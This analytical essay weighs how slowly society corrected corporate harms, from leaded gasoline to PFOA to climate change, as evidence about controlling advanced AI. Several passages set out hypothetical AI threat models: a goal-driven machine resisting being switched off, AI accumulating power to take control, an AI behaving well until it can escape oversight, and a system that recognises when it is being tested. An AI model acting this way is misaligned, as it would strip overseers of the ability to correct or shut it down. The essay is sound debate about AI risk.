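# The slow correction of corporate harms, from leaded gasoline to climate change, as evidence about controlling AI

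## Why companies are compared with AI systems, and how a correction is timed

During the twentieth century, companies sold leaded gasoline, cigarettes, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and fossil fuels while evidence grew that these products harmed people or the atmosphere. Governments and courts eventually restricted most of them, usually long after the first warnings. People on both sides of the debate about the danger of advanced AI now cite these histories, because a large company resembles an AI system in that it can pursue a goal with more skill and reach than any single person, and the goal can leave out things that people care about.

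*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public Facebook argument from autumn 2019 in which both readings of the history appeared. It began when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American. They claimed that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, so an accidental AI takeover is unlikely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that the danger needs no such drive. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. LeCun thought that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards. He wrote that societies have long used laws to repair bad goals in people, and that they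 do the same for "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He added that this second kind of repair "occasionally fails", and rated those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

Russell drew the opposite conclusion from the same companies. Crediting the computer scientist Danny Hillis, Russell listed profit maximization in fossil fuel companies among systems that people had built around the wrong goal, alongside social media feeds that maximize clicks. When LeCun wrote that someone has to design an existential threat deliberately, Russell answered with climate change. Nobody created the corporation to endanger humanity, yet in Russell's telling the fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago, planned for it, lost the academic argument and "won in the real world". Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who did the most to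 mediate, also mentioned tobacco, describing companies "lying to have you buy their cigarettes or their oil". Bengio also worried that as organizations grow more powerful, they can exploit gaps in the rules more easily and leave society less time to react.

LeCun and Russell agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so society must be able to revise those incentives. He asked for a mechanism to change goals "quickly when issues surface". Comparing when corporate harms surfaced with when they were corrected is a partial test of whether society has managed this with companies.

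### A firm whose profit leaves out a cost

An *optimizer* is a system that chooses its actions to raise some quantity, such as profit or a score, called its *objective*. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes most AI this way, with people fixing the objective and the machine finding the actions that best achieve it. An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not count in the company's objective. Pollution is the traditional example in economics. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that the polluter weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the neighbors' medical bills. An optimizer is *misaligned* when it pursues an objective that conflicts with what the people affected want.

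DuPont, for example, used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. That May, executives met to consider three options: stop using the chemical, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it and do nothing about the waste. They chose the third option, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

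Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents that came out in later lawsuits to estimate the costs of the choice in 1984 dollars. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in present value. Going without it cost the neighbors at least $369 million in illness and death. That estimate is deliberately low because it covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts.

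DuPont's own sum looked different. Its fines and settlements eventually passed $1 billion, but most of the money fell due in 2017, and a payment 33 years away weighs little in a present-value calculation. At the interest rates of 1984 the whole bill came to about $100 million. Let π be the probability, as managers saw it in 1984, that anyone would catch and punish the company. Leaving out the incinerator raised expected profit whenever

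$18.8 million > π × $100 million,

which means whenever π was below about 19%. Shapira and Zingales cannot establish what probability the managers had in mind, but they find it hard to believe that it was higher, because DuPont's exposure later depended on a run of unlikely events. (The lawyer who uncovered the story had made a career of defending chemical companies.) For society as a whole the comparison was $18.8 million against $369 million, and the incinerator was an obvious bargain.

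The standard remedy goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. A tax of $369 million would have put the missing cost into DuPont's objective, and the incinerator would have saved the company many times its price. In the 2019 thread, LeCun described laws as extra terms in an objective, and Russell agreed that society can measure pollution and charge for it, "unless the offender is too powerful". A more basic obstacle is that a government can only tax what it knows about, and the communities and regulators around the plant knew almost nothing about PFOA until a lawsuit revealed it in the early 2000s.

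### In what sense a company optimizes anything

The arithmetic shows that polluting was consistent with maximizing profit, but not that any one person at DuPont did the calculation. The executives at the 1984 meeting understood that the medical and legal departments favored stopping, but they feared for a very profitable business. The memo of the meeting recorded a "consensus" that low-level chronic exposure was no health hazard, and omitted key facts about the chemical. Shapira and Zingales found repeated decisions to carry on and not to pay for studies that might have settled the matter, but no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone.

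In *Theory of the Firm*, one of the founding papers on how owners and managers deal with each other, Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that a firm is a "legal fiction" in which many people's conflicting aims reach a balance through contracts. On their view, it is a mistake to attribute motives to a firm, just as it would be to think of the wheat market as a person, because the behavior of either is an outcome that no participant need have intended.

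The mixed aims of the people in a company are a good reason to be careful with the word "optimizer", but they don't invalidate the comparison. Profit can heavily outweigh the other aims. Most members of DuPont's 1984 board benefited from an incentive plan that depended on the company's earnings, and its executives held about 1.5 million stock options between them. When pay and promotion depend on profit, a company will tend to act like a profit optimizer despite its people's mixed aims, though more reliably in some decisions than in others. Those aims still matter because a company doctor or lawyer can object and leave a written record.

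Hillis's own version of the comparison differs from the one Russell credits to him. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) called corporations superpowerful intelligences that already exist, with "emergent goals" that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, employees and customers. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) had already written that no intelligent chief executive believes the firm efficiently serves its shareholders. So Hillis sees the danger in a corporation drifting away from the objective people gave it, whereas Russell sees it in the corporation pursuing exactly that objective.

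If Russell is right, a well-aimed tax repairs the objective, but if Hillis is right, the organization may also try to influence the people who write the tax. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a similar point in the discussion after Hillis's 2019 talk, saying that a small restaurant will not try to control restaurant regulation but a huge chain can. The psychologist Alison Gopnik was less worried, arguing that people became much healthier on average after corporations and nation states appeared, so the goals of such organizations need not conflict with human ones. Hillis replied that it depends on the balance of power, which technology may be shifting toward the largest corporations.

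### Timing a correction

A *correction* is a binding change, by law, court or treaty, that ends most of a harm. The *correction lag* is the number of years between the first credible warning and the correction. People can reasonably disagree about both dates, and there are usually at least six to choose from in a harm's history. PFOA is again the example, with dates from Shapira and Zingales.

| Date | What it marks | PFOA at DuPont |
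|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | The earliest public or official warning by a qualified person that named the harm and gave grounds for it | Early 2000s, through a lawsuit |
| The company's own knowledge | People inside the company have evidence of harm | Early 1960s (enlarged livers in test animals); 1984 (PFOA in local tap water) |
| Scientific agreement | Independent experts accept the link | 2012 (a science panel links PFOA to six diseases) |
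| First binding rule | A law, court or treaty first constrains the company | 2004 (a settlement commits DuPont to an independent health study, while use continues) |
| Effective end of the harm | The harmful activity has mostly stopped | 2013 (DuPont stops using PFOA) |
| Recovery | The damage already done has mostly healed | Still open, since PFOA does not break down in the environment |

Use ended about fifty years after the evidence from animal livers, 29 years after the evidence from tap water, roughly a decade after the lawsuit, and one year after the science panel's findings. All four figures are correct, so someone could praise or condemn the system by choosing where to start counting.

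The strict definition, which starts the clock at a public or official warning, gives roughly a decade here. That makes DuPont look better than it should, because secrecy delayed the starting date. But if we start from the company's own knowledge, we blame regulators for failing to act on documents they had never seen. The word "qualified" also excludes the Tennants, a family of farmers near the plant. In the mid-1990s they complained, correctly, that water from a creek beside a DuPont landfill was killing their cattle, and local regulators told them that they were looking after the animals badly.

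People can disagree even about when a harmful use ended. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a chemical from the same family whose long-term health effects remain unsettled.

Measuring the lag in a correction from the first credible warning owes much to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which asked contributors to identify the date of that warning for each hazard in fourteen case studies. For asbestos, the date was 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the jagged dust injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last common form, in 1998, a lag of 100 years. But Deane had warned about injury from dust. The evidence that asbestos causes cancer came later, so the lag for cancer should start later.

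The account given by Turner & Newall, a British asbestos firm, would start the lag later still. In January 1938 its chairman told shareholders that the directors had learned of the danger only "within comparatively recent years", according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group that finds this hard to believe. If that is true, the lag was little more than sixty years. But Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, had already written in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease "were badly missed", as quoted in Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*.

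The choice of end date can matter as much. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, so the European Environment Agency cited a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 more of them in western Europe over the following 35 years, whether or not asbestos was banned. If the count ends at recovery instead of the ban, the asbestos case lasts into the 2030s at least. The agency dated the warning about CFCs to 1974, while granting that scientists may have missed earlier clues. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to limit them worldwide, in 1987, so the delay was either three years or thirteen. The three-year figure shouldn't be compared with a century for asbestos, because the 1977 ban was only a first binding rule and covered one use in one country. A fair comparison has to measure every case between the same two kinds of event, and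 it helps to also give the dates when the company knew of the harm and when recovery came.

### Five cases and three answers

The argument relies mostly on five cases. Leaded gasoline spread lead, a nerve poison, through car exhaust and harmed children most. Cigarette companies sold a product that kills a large share of its regular users, and they paid for *manufactured doubt*, research and publicity meant to make strong evidence look uncertain. Asbestos, a cheap fireproof mineral, went into buildings and ships for decades while the people who worked with it fell ill. CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and governments acted on them comparatively fast. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and governments have so far corrected only part of that harm.

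LeCun argues that the record is reassuring because the law eventually corrected most of these harms, even though the companies were rich and skilled and had every reason to resist. This is reassuring about AI only if the corrections came from something society can do again, rather than from luck, such as a cheap substitute arriving at the right moment.

Russell finds the record alarming because the delays lasted decades, the largest harm is still growing, and the organizations resisting correction had human staff and moved at human speed. If slow science, rather than the companies, caused most of the delay, the cases are weaker evidence that a capable optimizer can hold off correction.

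The record may also be poor evidence about AI in either direction. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, grants that corporations can do mental work far beyond any one person if the work splits into many human-sized pieces. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity. If this view of companies is right, even a perfect record of controlling them would not show how people would fare against a *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

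## The case that society does bring harmful companies under control

The most careful argument that companies are a reassuring precedent comes from Katja Grace, who takes the danger of AI seriously and works at AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for flaws in the usual argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. (X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.) Her last objection is that the usual argument would also prove that corporations destroy the world.

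### The same argument with "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace begins by stating the standard case in three steps. First, AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, because people find goal-directed systems useful and will pay for them. Second, those goals will probably be terrible for people, about as bad as an empty universe. The reasons are that nobody knows how to specify what humans want, most goals give a system some reason to gather power, and a goal that is disastrous in the long run can be profitable at first. Third, if many such systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future from humans, either quickly through better technology and scheming or slowly by accumulating resources.

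Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, which is what makes them valuable, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society would approve of. Her example of an AI told to maximize a company's revenue hardly needs changing. Such an AI could serve the company well for a while, then gather enough influence to harm society openly. Because a corporation can do mental work far beyond any individual's ability, it ought to be able to outmaneuver individuals and take control. A couple of the supporting reasons don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

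The argument for AI risk also implies that we should expect corporations to ruin the world. Grace agrees that it "does point at real issues with corporations", but people do not generally think those issues could end humanity. If the premises fit companies but the conclusion doesn't, the argument is missing a premise that is true of AI and false of companies.

Grace anticipates the reply that companies consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that companies are perhaps not smart enough or not coherent enough to be deadly. She doesn't deny any of this, but says the original argument then has to mention these differences and depend on them. If companies are safe because humans staff them, someone has to show that the absence of human staff would make AI deadly. If they are safe because their intelligence is limited, someone has to estimate how much intelligence is too much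 and explain why AI will exceed it.

This is a narrower result than "companies turned out fine, so AI will too". Grace ends the essay thinking that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she cannot see how anyone could call it overwhelmingly likely. A person who fears AI can also add the missing premise that AI will be far more capable than any company, but a claim about how much more capable AI will be needs its own evidence.

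Elsewhere in the essay Grace offers two ideas that help explain why companies might stay manageable. One is that an agent doesn't need good values if its surroundings reward good behavior. Particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. (She suspects that incentives can keep a narrower range of goals in line when the agent is more capable.)

The other idea is that individuals get most of their power from the society around them. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his advantage to other people's accumulated work and to the rights and roles that society gives him. Grace uses this to argue that an AI's power would depend partly on what people let it do. The argument fits companies at least as well.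 DuPont needed courts to enforce its contracts, banks to lend it money, and regulators to let it run a landfill, and lawmakers can take such things away.

### LeCun's appeal to corporate law

LeCun returned to the comparison in the spring of 2023, in an argument on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had called for a worldwide shutdown of AI development. LeCun held that aligning AI would be manageable, and offered corporate law as evidence that people already know how to control superhuman entities. Yudkowsky disputed that corporations are superhuman. He replied that groups of people scale badly, and doubted that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance.

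Legal scholars have since developed the idea that law has accumulated experience with this problem. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that the concerns behind AI alignment are close to, and sometimes the same as, those that law has dealt with for centuries. Earlier writers had mostly treated law as an umpire that penalizes bad AI systems. This article adds the role of a "coach", since AI systems can learn from the solutions recorded in statutes and court decisions. That is a good reason to study law, but it doesn't show that law has handled these concerns well.

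LeCun also gives a reason to expect that the worst case will never arise. In an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news outlet, he compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, before they existed, but engineers later put enormous effort into making them reliable, and people now fly without worrying. If AI can't be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". His examples were nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous.

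These examples differ from the corporate cases in ways that favor LeCun's argument. When a jet crashes, the public learns of it at once and the airline loses passengers, but asbestos cancers appear decades after exposure. Nuclear cars never became an industry, so no company had sales to defend when people decided against them, whereas leaded gasoline and cigarettes were already big businesses when the evidence against them grew strong. LeCun also told the interviewer that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody has an incentive to build them unless they have bad intentions. Cigarettes are a counterexample, because smokers kept buying them after learning they were deadly.

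His prediction about the AI of the time is an early test of the claim that people stop when something is unsafe. He called chatbots such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that better designs would replace that type of system within five years. He didn't believe making them larger would lead to human-level intelligence. The prediction has until 2028 to come true, but so far companies have made these systems much more capable and sold them to far more people.

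### Hanson on liability and competition

The economist Robin Hanson expects the pressures that restrain companies to restrain AI too. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he points out that large organizations, which he calls "superintelligent", already supply most AI. They test it closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage it causes. Customers can also switch to a competitor whose AI is about as good. Hanson therefore expects "lawful capitalism" to continue, with many firms supplying many AIs, and law and competition pushing each firm to keep its AIs civil. He thinks the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

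AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* illustrates the mechanism with a household robot. You ask it to stick a knife in the dishwasher, and it stabs you instead. You or your family can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand, so manufacturers gradually learn to build robots that don't stab people. But according to the page, this works only as long as AI systems leave the legal order intact.

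Hanson's argument doesn't require AIs or companies to be kind. Economists, he writes, think people obey laws mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and an AI could be deterred in the same way. A group planning to seize everyone else's property also has to worry that it will be the next target. In a shorter post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and criticizes, Hanson wrote that organizations are hard to control, but competition keeps them tolerable, and so "we mostly keep our orgs under control".

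Whether a harm gets corrected depends a lot on who gets hurt. Hanson says that when an AI's values are slightly wrong, its makers and their customers "mostly pay the price", which gives them a reason to look for mistakes. That is true of the robot and the knife, but DuPont's customers got good pans while its neighbors got sick. Of the five main cases, only cigarettes did most of their damage to the customers. Asbestos mainly harmed workers, and leaded gasoline, CFCs and fossil fuels harmed enormous numbers of people who had no say in the sale. Competition doesn't help such people, and it can make things worse, because a company that pays to prevent the harm has higher costs than its rivals. Hanson mentions pollution but says that such cases "are rare", which is hard to agree with when fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.

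His remedy for harm to outsiders is to extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry enough insurance. The insurance matters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. An insurer that had to cover all the damage would charge for the full risk in advance, if any insurer were rich enough to cover it.

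After the very largest harms, nobody would be left to sue. Hanson replies that every such disaster probably has many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, and that courts can act on those. An essay in Noema, a magazine about politics and technology, also considers near misses but argues that ordinary damages are inadequate, because they cover only the harm that happened and not the catastrophe that almost did. It adds that an AI with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a real chance to escape human control, leaving no near miss to learn from. The legal publication Lawfare gives lawsuits an important but "subsidiary" role in governing the most advanced AI.

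Lawsuits over harm from AI have already begun. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. Patients have also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems improperly denied them care. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to control AI companies while Washington is gridlocked. Hanson would expect such lawsuits to make companies more careful, but they require someone who has already been hurt and can show who caused the harm.

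### The historical record at its strongest

Grace, LeCun and Hanson appeal to the record of companies in fairly general terms, and the five cases strengthen their argument. People discovered all five harms, and rich countries then cut most of them sharply. Drivers there no longer use leaded gasoline, far fewer adults smoke than in the mid-twentieth century, and asbestos has largely disappeared from new buildings. Production of CFCs has almost stopped worldwide. Fossil fuels are the exception, though some rich countries now emit less carbon dioxide than they once did.

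The companies lost these fights even though they could still hire scientists, lobby lawmakers and defend themselves in court. They mostly obeyed binding rules once those were in place, and lawsuits drove several large asbestos producers into bankruptcy. On this view, the cases show that a wealthy organization with a bad objective can delay being brought under control but can't prevent it indefinitely, because scientists, reporters, courts and voters do not all depend on it.

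People also got better at controlling harmful companies with practice. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public, and lawyers in later cases knew to look for similar records. The health study that came out of the PFOA settlement gave DuPont's neighbors the scientific evidence they had lacked. Governments kept adding chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, and in 2016 they extended it to a group of CFC substitutes that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate.

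*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as saying that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organizations. People learned by dealing with actual companies, and Hanson thinks they will learn to control AI the same way, from experience with working systems.

PFOA also shows how limited the learning was. By the time DuPont's executives chose to keep polluting in 1984, the United States had an environmental agency, had restricted lead in gasoline and had banned CFCs in aerosol cans. Even so, the plant's neighbors didn't find out about PFOA for almost two decades. Experience had made governments better at restricting known hazards, but had helped them much less in finding hazards that companies kept secret.

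### What "under control" means

Grace says people can keep the problems that companies cause under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". With this joke, Grace concedes a real weakness, because the three arguments need different definitions.

Grace needs only a weak standard of control. She is arguing against a prediction of human extinction or something about as bad, so she can answer it by pointing out that companies haven't come close to causing that. By this standard, asbestos was under control even in the years when it was killing the most people.

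LeCun's argument depends on a stronger claim. Corporate law is evidence that people can repair a bad objective only if the repair comes while it can still prevent most of the damage. Britain's century of delay over asbestos is hard to call control in that sense. Hanson's standard, "tolerable", falls somewhere between this one and the weaker one. Whether a harm was tolerable depends partly on whom you ask, and DuPont's managers would probably have answered differently from the people who drank the water near its plant.

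So a person can accept Grace's argument and still think the record is terrible. Someone could also be impressed by how well courts and treaties work on ordinary harms but doubt that this is much evidence about extinction.

### Only survivors can look back

Using survival as evidence has a further problem. Suppose companies have a 1% chance per century of ending civilization in one world and a 50% chance in another. In both worlds, anyone who looks back at the end of the century will find that civilization survived, since otherwise nobody would be looking. By this reasoning, people can't infer which world they live in just from the fact that companies haven't destroyed it.

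But this objection weakens only one part of the evidence. Harms that kill thousands or even millions of people leave many others to record them, so the record of those harms isn't distorted in the same way. If the chance of ruin were 50% per century, there would probably be many narrow escapes. Of the five cases, only ozone depletion and climate change look at all like narrow escapes, and governments acted fairly quickly on ozone depletion. This is modest evidence that ordinary companies have been unlikely to end civilization.

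The historical record is less useful for harms of a new kind. One of LeCun's critics imagined a company with a button that had a 50% chance of multiplying its revenue by ten and a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. The critic was sure that the company would press it. That seems too certain, since the executives would die too, but the five histories can't settle the question because none of these companies faced such a choice. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about a mistake that can happen only once, because any new corporate law would come too late.

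### Governments are more powerful than companies

The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any company. If the danger grows with power, the record of governments should matter more than that of companies, and it is much worse. Governments have started wars and deliberately killed millions of people. They have built nuclear arsenals large enough to threaten civilization and have apparently come close to using them more than once.

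One reply to Grace uses a thought experiment in which we contact another Earth where no organization is larger than a family, and its people want to know whether larger ones would be dangerous. Telling them about DuPont but leaving out the states that built nuclear weapons would be misleading. LeCun can't easily exclude governments either, since he named them alongside corporations in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

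Governments may even be the reason companies look so manageable. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and a powerful state would probably act against any company that threatened to become its rival. The bans, court judgments and treaties in the five cases all relied on states that could force companies to comply. This may mean that people can control an organization when a stronger one has power over it.

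The record of governments is partly reassuring. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. People have removed bad governments through elections, revolts and foreign armies, and many countries have constitutions and independent courts that limit their rulers' power. How states have handled companies is a reasonable guide if AI systems remain weaker than states. If AI systems become stronger, the closest precedent is how people have dealt with their own governments, which has sometimes taken a war.

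## The case that the same record is a warning

Stuart Russell bases his warning mostly on the fossil fuel industry. In a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, which the NZ Herald republished, Russell asked readers to think of the industry as an AI system that people gave the fixed objective of maximizing profit. "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine," he said. In his view, the industry has won, and it outwitted the rest of humanity because it is a sort of superintelligent entity.

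Much of Russell's complaint about AI is that its objective is fixed. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he warned that success in building ever more capable machines of this type could be catastrophic. He thinks shareholder capitalism already has the same flaw. He wants to build AI systems that check in with people from time to time to make sure they are still doing the right thing. An oil company that worked like this would treat a warning about the climate as information about what it should do, not as a threat to its sales.

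If Russell is right about the "human components", a company's staff offer little protection, because employees with decent values can still do whatever job profit calls for. DuPont, for example, kept using PFOA although its medical and legal departments favored stopping.

The word "superintelligent" fits corporations less well. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, rates companies as about equal to a capable person, and sometimes worse, except on work that can be divided easily among many people. But lobbying is that kind of work, because an industry can send different people to every legislature at once, so it could outmaneuver the public politically without having a superhuman idea.

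Russell has since extended the charge to governments. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026).

### Leaded gasoline and the man who sold it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the twelfth chapter, they ask why people would keep building something so dangerous, and they answer partly with the example of Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded gasoline. According to a review of the book in India's World, Midgley took a vacation to recover from lead poisoning, then returned to promote the fuel as safe.

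The story answers the natural objection that AI executives can't be building anything that deadly, since they would die along with everyone else. Midgley had evidence of the harm in his own body, and it didn't stop him. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that he deluded himself, and that scientists do this quite often. They also mention Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 by one of his own experimental engines, and Isaac Newton, who got mercury poisoning from his alchemy.

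Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, whose work helped others argue before Congress that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. Fisher died of colon cancer, which they say long-term smokers get 39% more often than nonsmokers, and they think there is a decent chance that his own mistake killed him. If smoking explains the whole difference, that chance is about 28% (0.39 divided by 1.39), so his cancer probably had another cause.

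The book attributes all this partly to money. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. They add that new scientific fields tend to be too optimistic, and that people struggle to believe in a disaster that authorities have called impossible, even after it has begun, as with Chernobyl and the Titanic.

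These stories are good evidence that an expert's confidence doesn't show that a technology is safe, even when the expert is sincere and personally exposed to it, but they aren't evidence that the technology is dangerous. Midgley was wrong because lead is poisonous, and his salary would have given him the same reason to defend a harmless additive.

### From the easier case to the harder one

Put as an argument, the warning goes like this:

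1. Companies act at human speed, rely on human employees, and depend on the law for their property and contracts.
2. Society still needed decades to correct several of the harms they caused.
3. Advanced AI systems may have none of these weaknesses.
4. So we should expect the same institutions to do worse against harmful AI systems than they did against harmful companies.

This is an *a fortiori* argument, which moves from an easier case to a harder one. Someone who can barely swim across a calm lake should expect trouble in a rough sea. The argument also partly meets Katja Grace's request by stating a difference between companies and AI that would make AI more dangerous.

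The philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms help show how AI might differ from companies. As AISafety.info explains, he distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: speed, quality and collective, which comes from combining many minds. Companies come closest to the collective kind. Software is faster than companies and can already act too fast for its supervisors. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes while engineers tried to work out what to turn off. The program did not resist being turned off, and the engineers eventually succeeded.

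The argument works only if companies are easier to control than AI overall, and in some ways they are harder. They have legal rights, lobbyists, and employees who vote. Engineers can copy an AI system, test it, retrain it and shut it down, whereas nobody could test DuPont repeatedly in a laboratory to see how often it poisoned the water. This advantage shrinks if the system can tell when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized official emissions tests and made the cars run clean only during the tests. Still, anyone making the argument has to weigh the ways in which AI is easier to control.

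The argument holds that companies were easier to correct because their human staff could object, leak documents or testify. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's description of companies as machines with human components. If staff really function as parts of a machine, removing them makes little difference, and the argument has to rely on AI's speed, ability and independence from the law. The two claims fit together better if staff restrained companies a little, but not enough.

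The case for a warning also depends on the companies having caused a good part of the delay. Asbestos cancer develops so slowly that some of the delay would have occurred even if every manufacturer had been honest. A harm from AI that appeared within weeks might get a much faster response.

Even if the argument succeeds, "worse" doesn't have to mean "too late". Let L be the correction lag, and let T be the time between the first credible warning and the *point of no return*, after which a correction can no longer prevent or undo the worst of a harm. A correction comes in time only if

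L < T.

The histories give values for companies of L, the lag before correction, and the argument gives a reason to expect a larger L for AI. Neither gives a value for AI of T, the time before the point of no return. Without T, we can't tell whether a given lag is survivable. Forty years would be if T were fifty, but even two years would be disastrous if T were one. Yudkowsky and Soares write, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, that "nobody knows what the point of no return is", or when it will come.

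*The Lemoine Effect*, also on the book's website, gives reasons to expect a long lag. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, that others rightly dismiss it, and that the subject is then hard to raise again when the technology improves. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Asbestos is a poor test of this idea because Lucy Deane's warning in 1898 was correct, but it does show that people can return their attention to a danger after ignoring it for a long time.

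Russell fears that people may need a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl before they take the problem of controlling AI seriously. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would help. They expect that an AI clumsy enough to cause an obvious accident will not be the kind that could kill everyone, so people won't see the accident as evidence about superintelligence. In all five corporate histories, people had time to study the victims or the damage and then act. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, they may not have that time with AI.

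### Hard to control, or in denial?

People who cite these histories often conflate the conclusion that companies are hard to control with the conclusion that companies building AI will deny its risks, though different facts support each.

The length of the delays is the best evidence that companies are hard to control. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned about the health effects of leaded gasoline at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. The phase-out began only in the 1970s. That delay would be just as worrying if every executive in the industry had been candid.

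The evidence for denial is what companies said and paid for. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) describes an industry that ignored early warnings about leaded gasoline and, as the product became more profitable, financed scientists willing to support it. DuPont's 1984 memo, with its "consensus" that low-level exposure was harmless, is also evidence of denial. These statements and payments would be evidence of denial even if regulators had seen through them and acted within a year. Denial probably lengthens delays, but how much is a separate question.

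The prediction of denial has fit the leading AI companies rather badly. Several executives have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone. Making Sense of the Death Race quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, putting the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. Thornhill's column did report that Russell criticized "denialism" among many in the AI industry, when Russell was something of an outlier.

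Some critics suspect that such warnings are a sales pitch, or a way to get governments to shut out smaller rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. People without a stake in the companies are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, though a company can still benefit from a sincere worry.

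Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Midgley's story doesn't quite fit these executives. They suggest instead that the people running AI companies have grown used to the risk, are too hopeful about their own plans, and don't feel the seriousness of what they are saying. They compare this risk with that of bridges, which engineers design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that. His range is a guess, while the bridge figure comes from calculation and long experience, but that difference doesn't seem to make his guess more reassuring.

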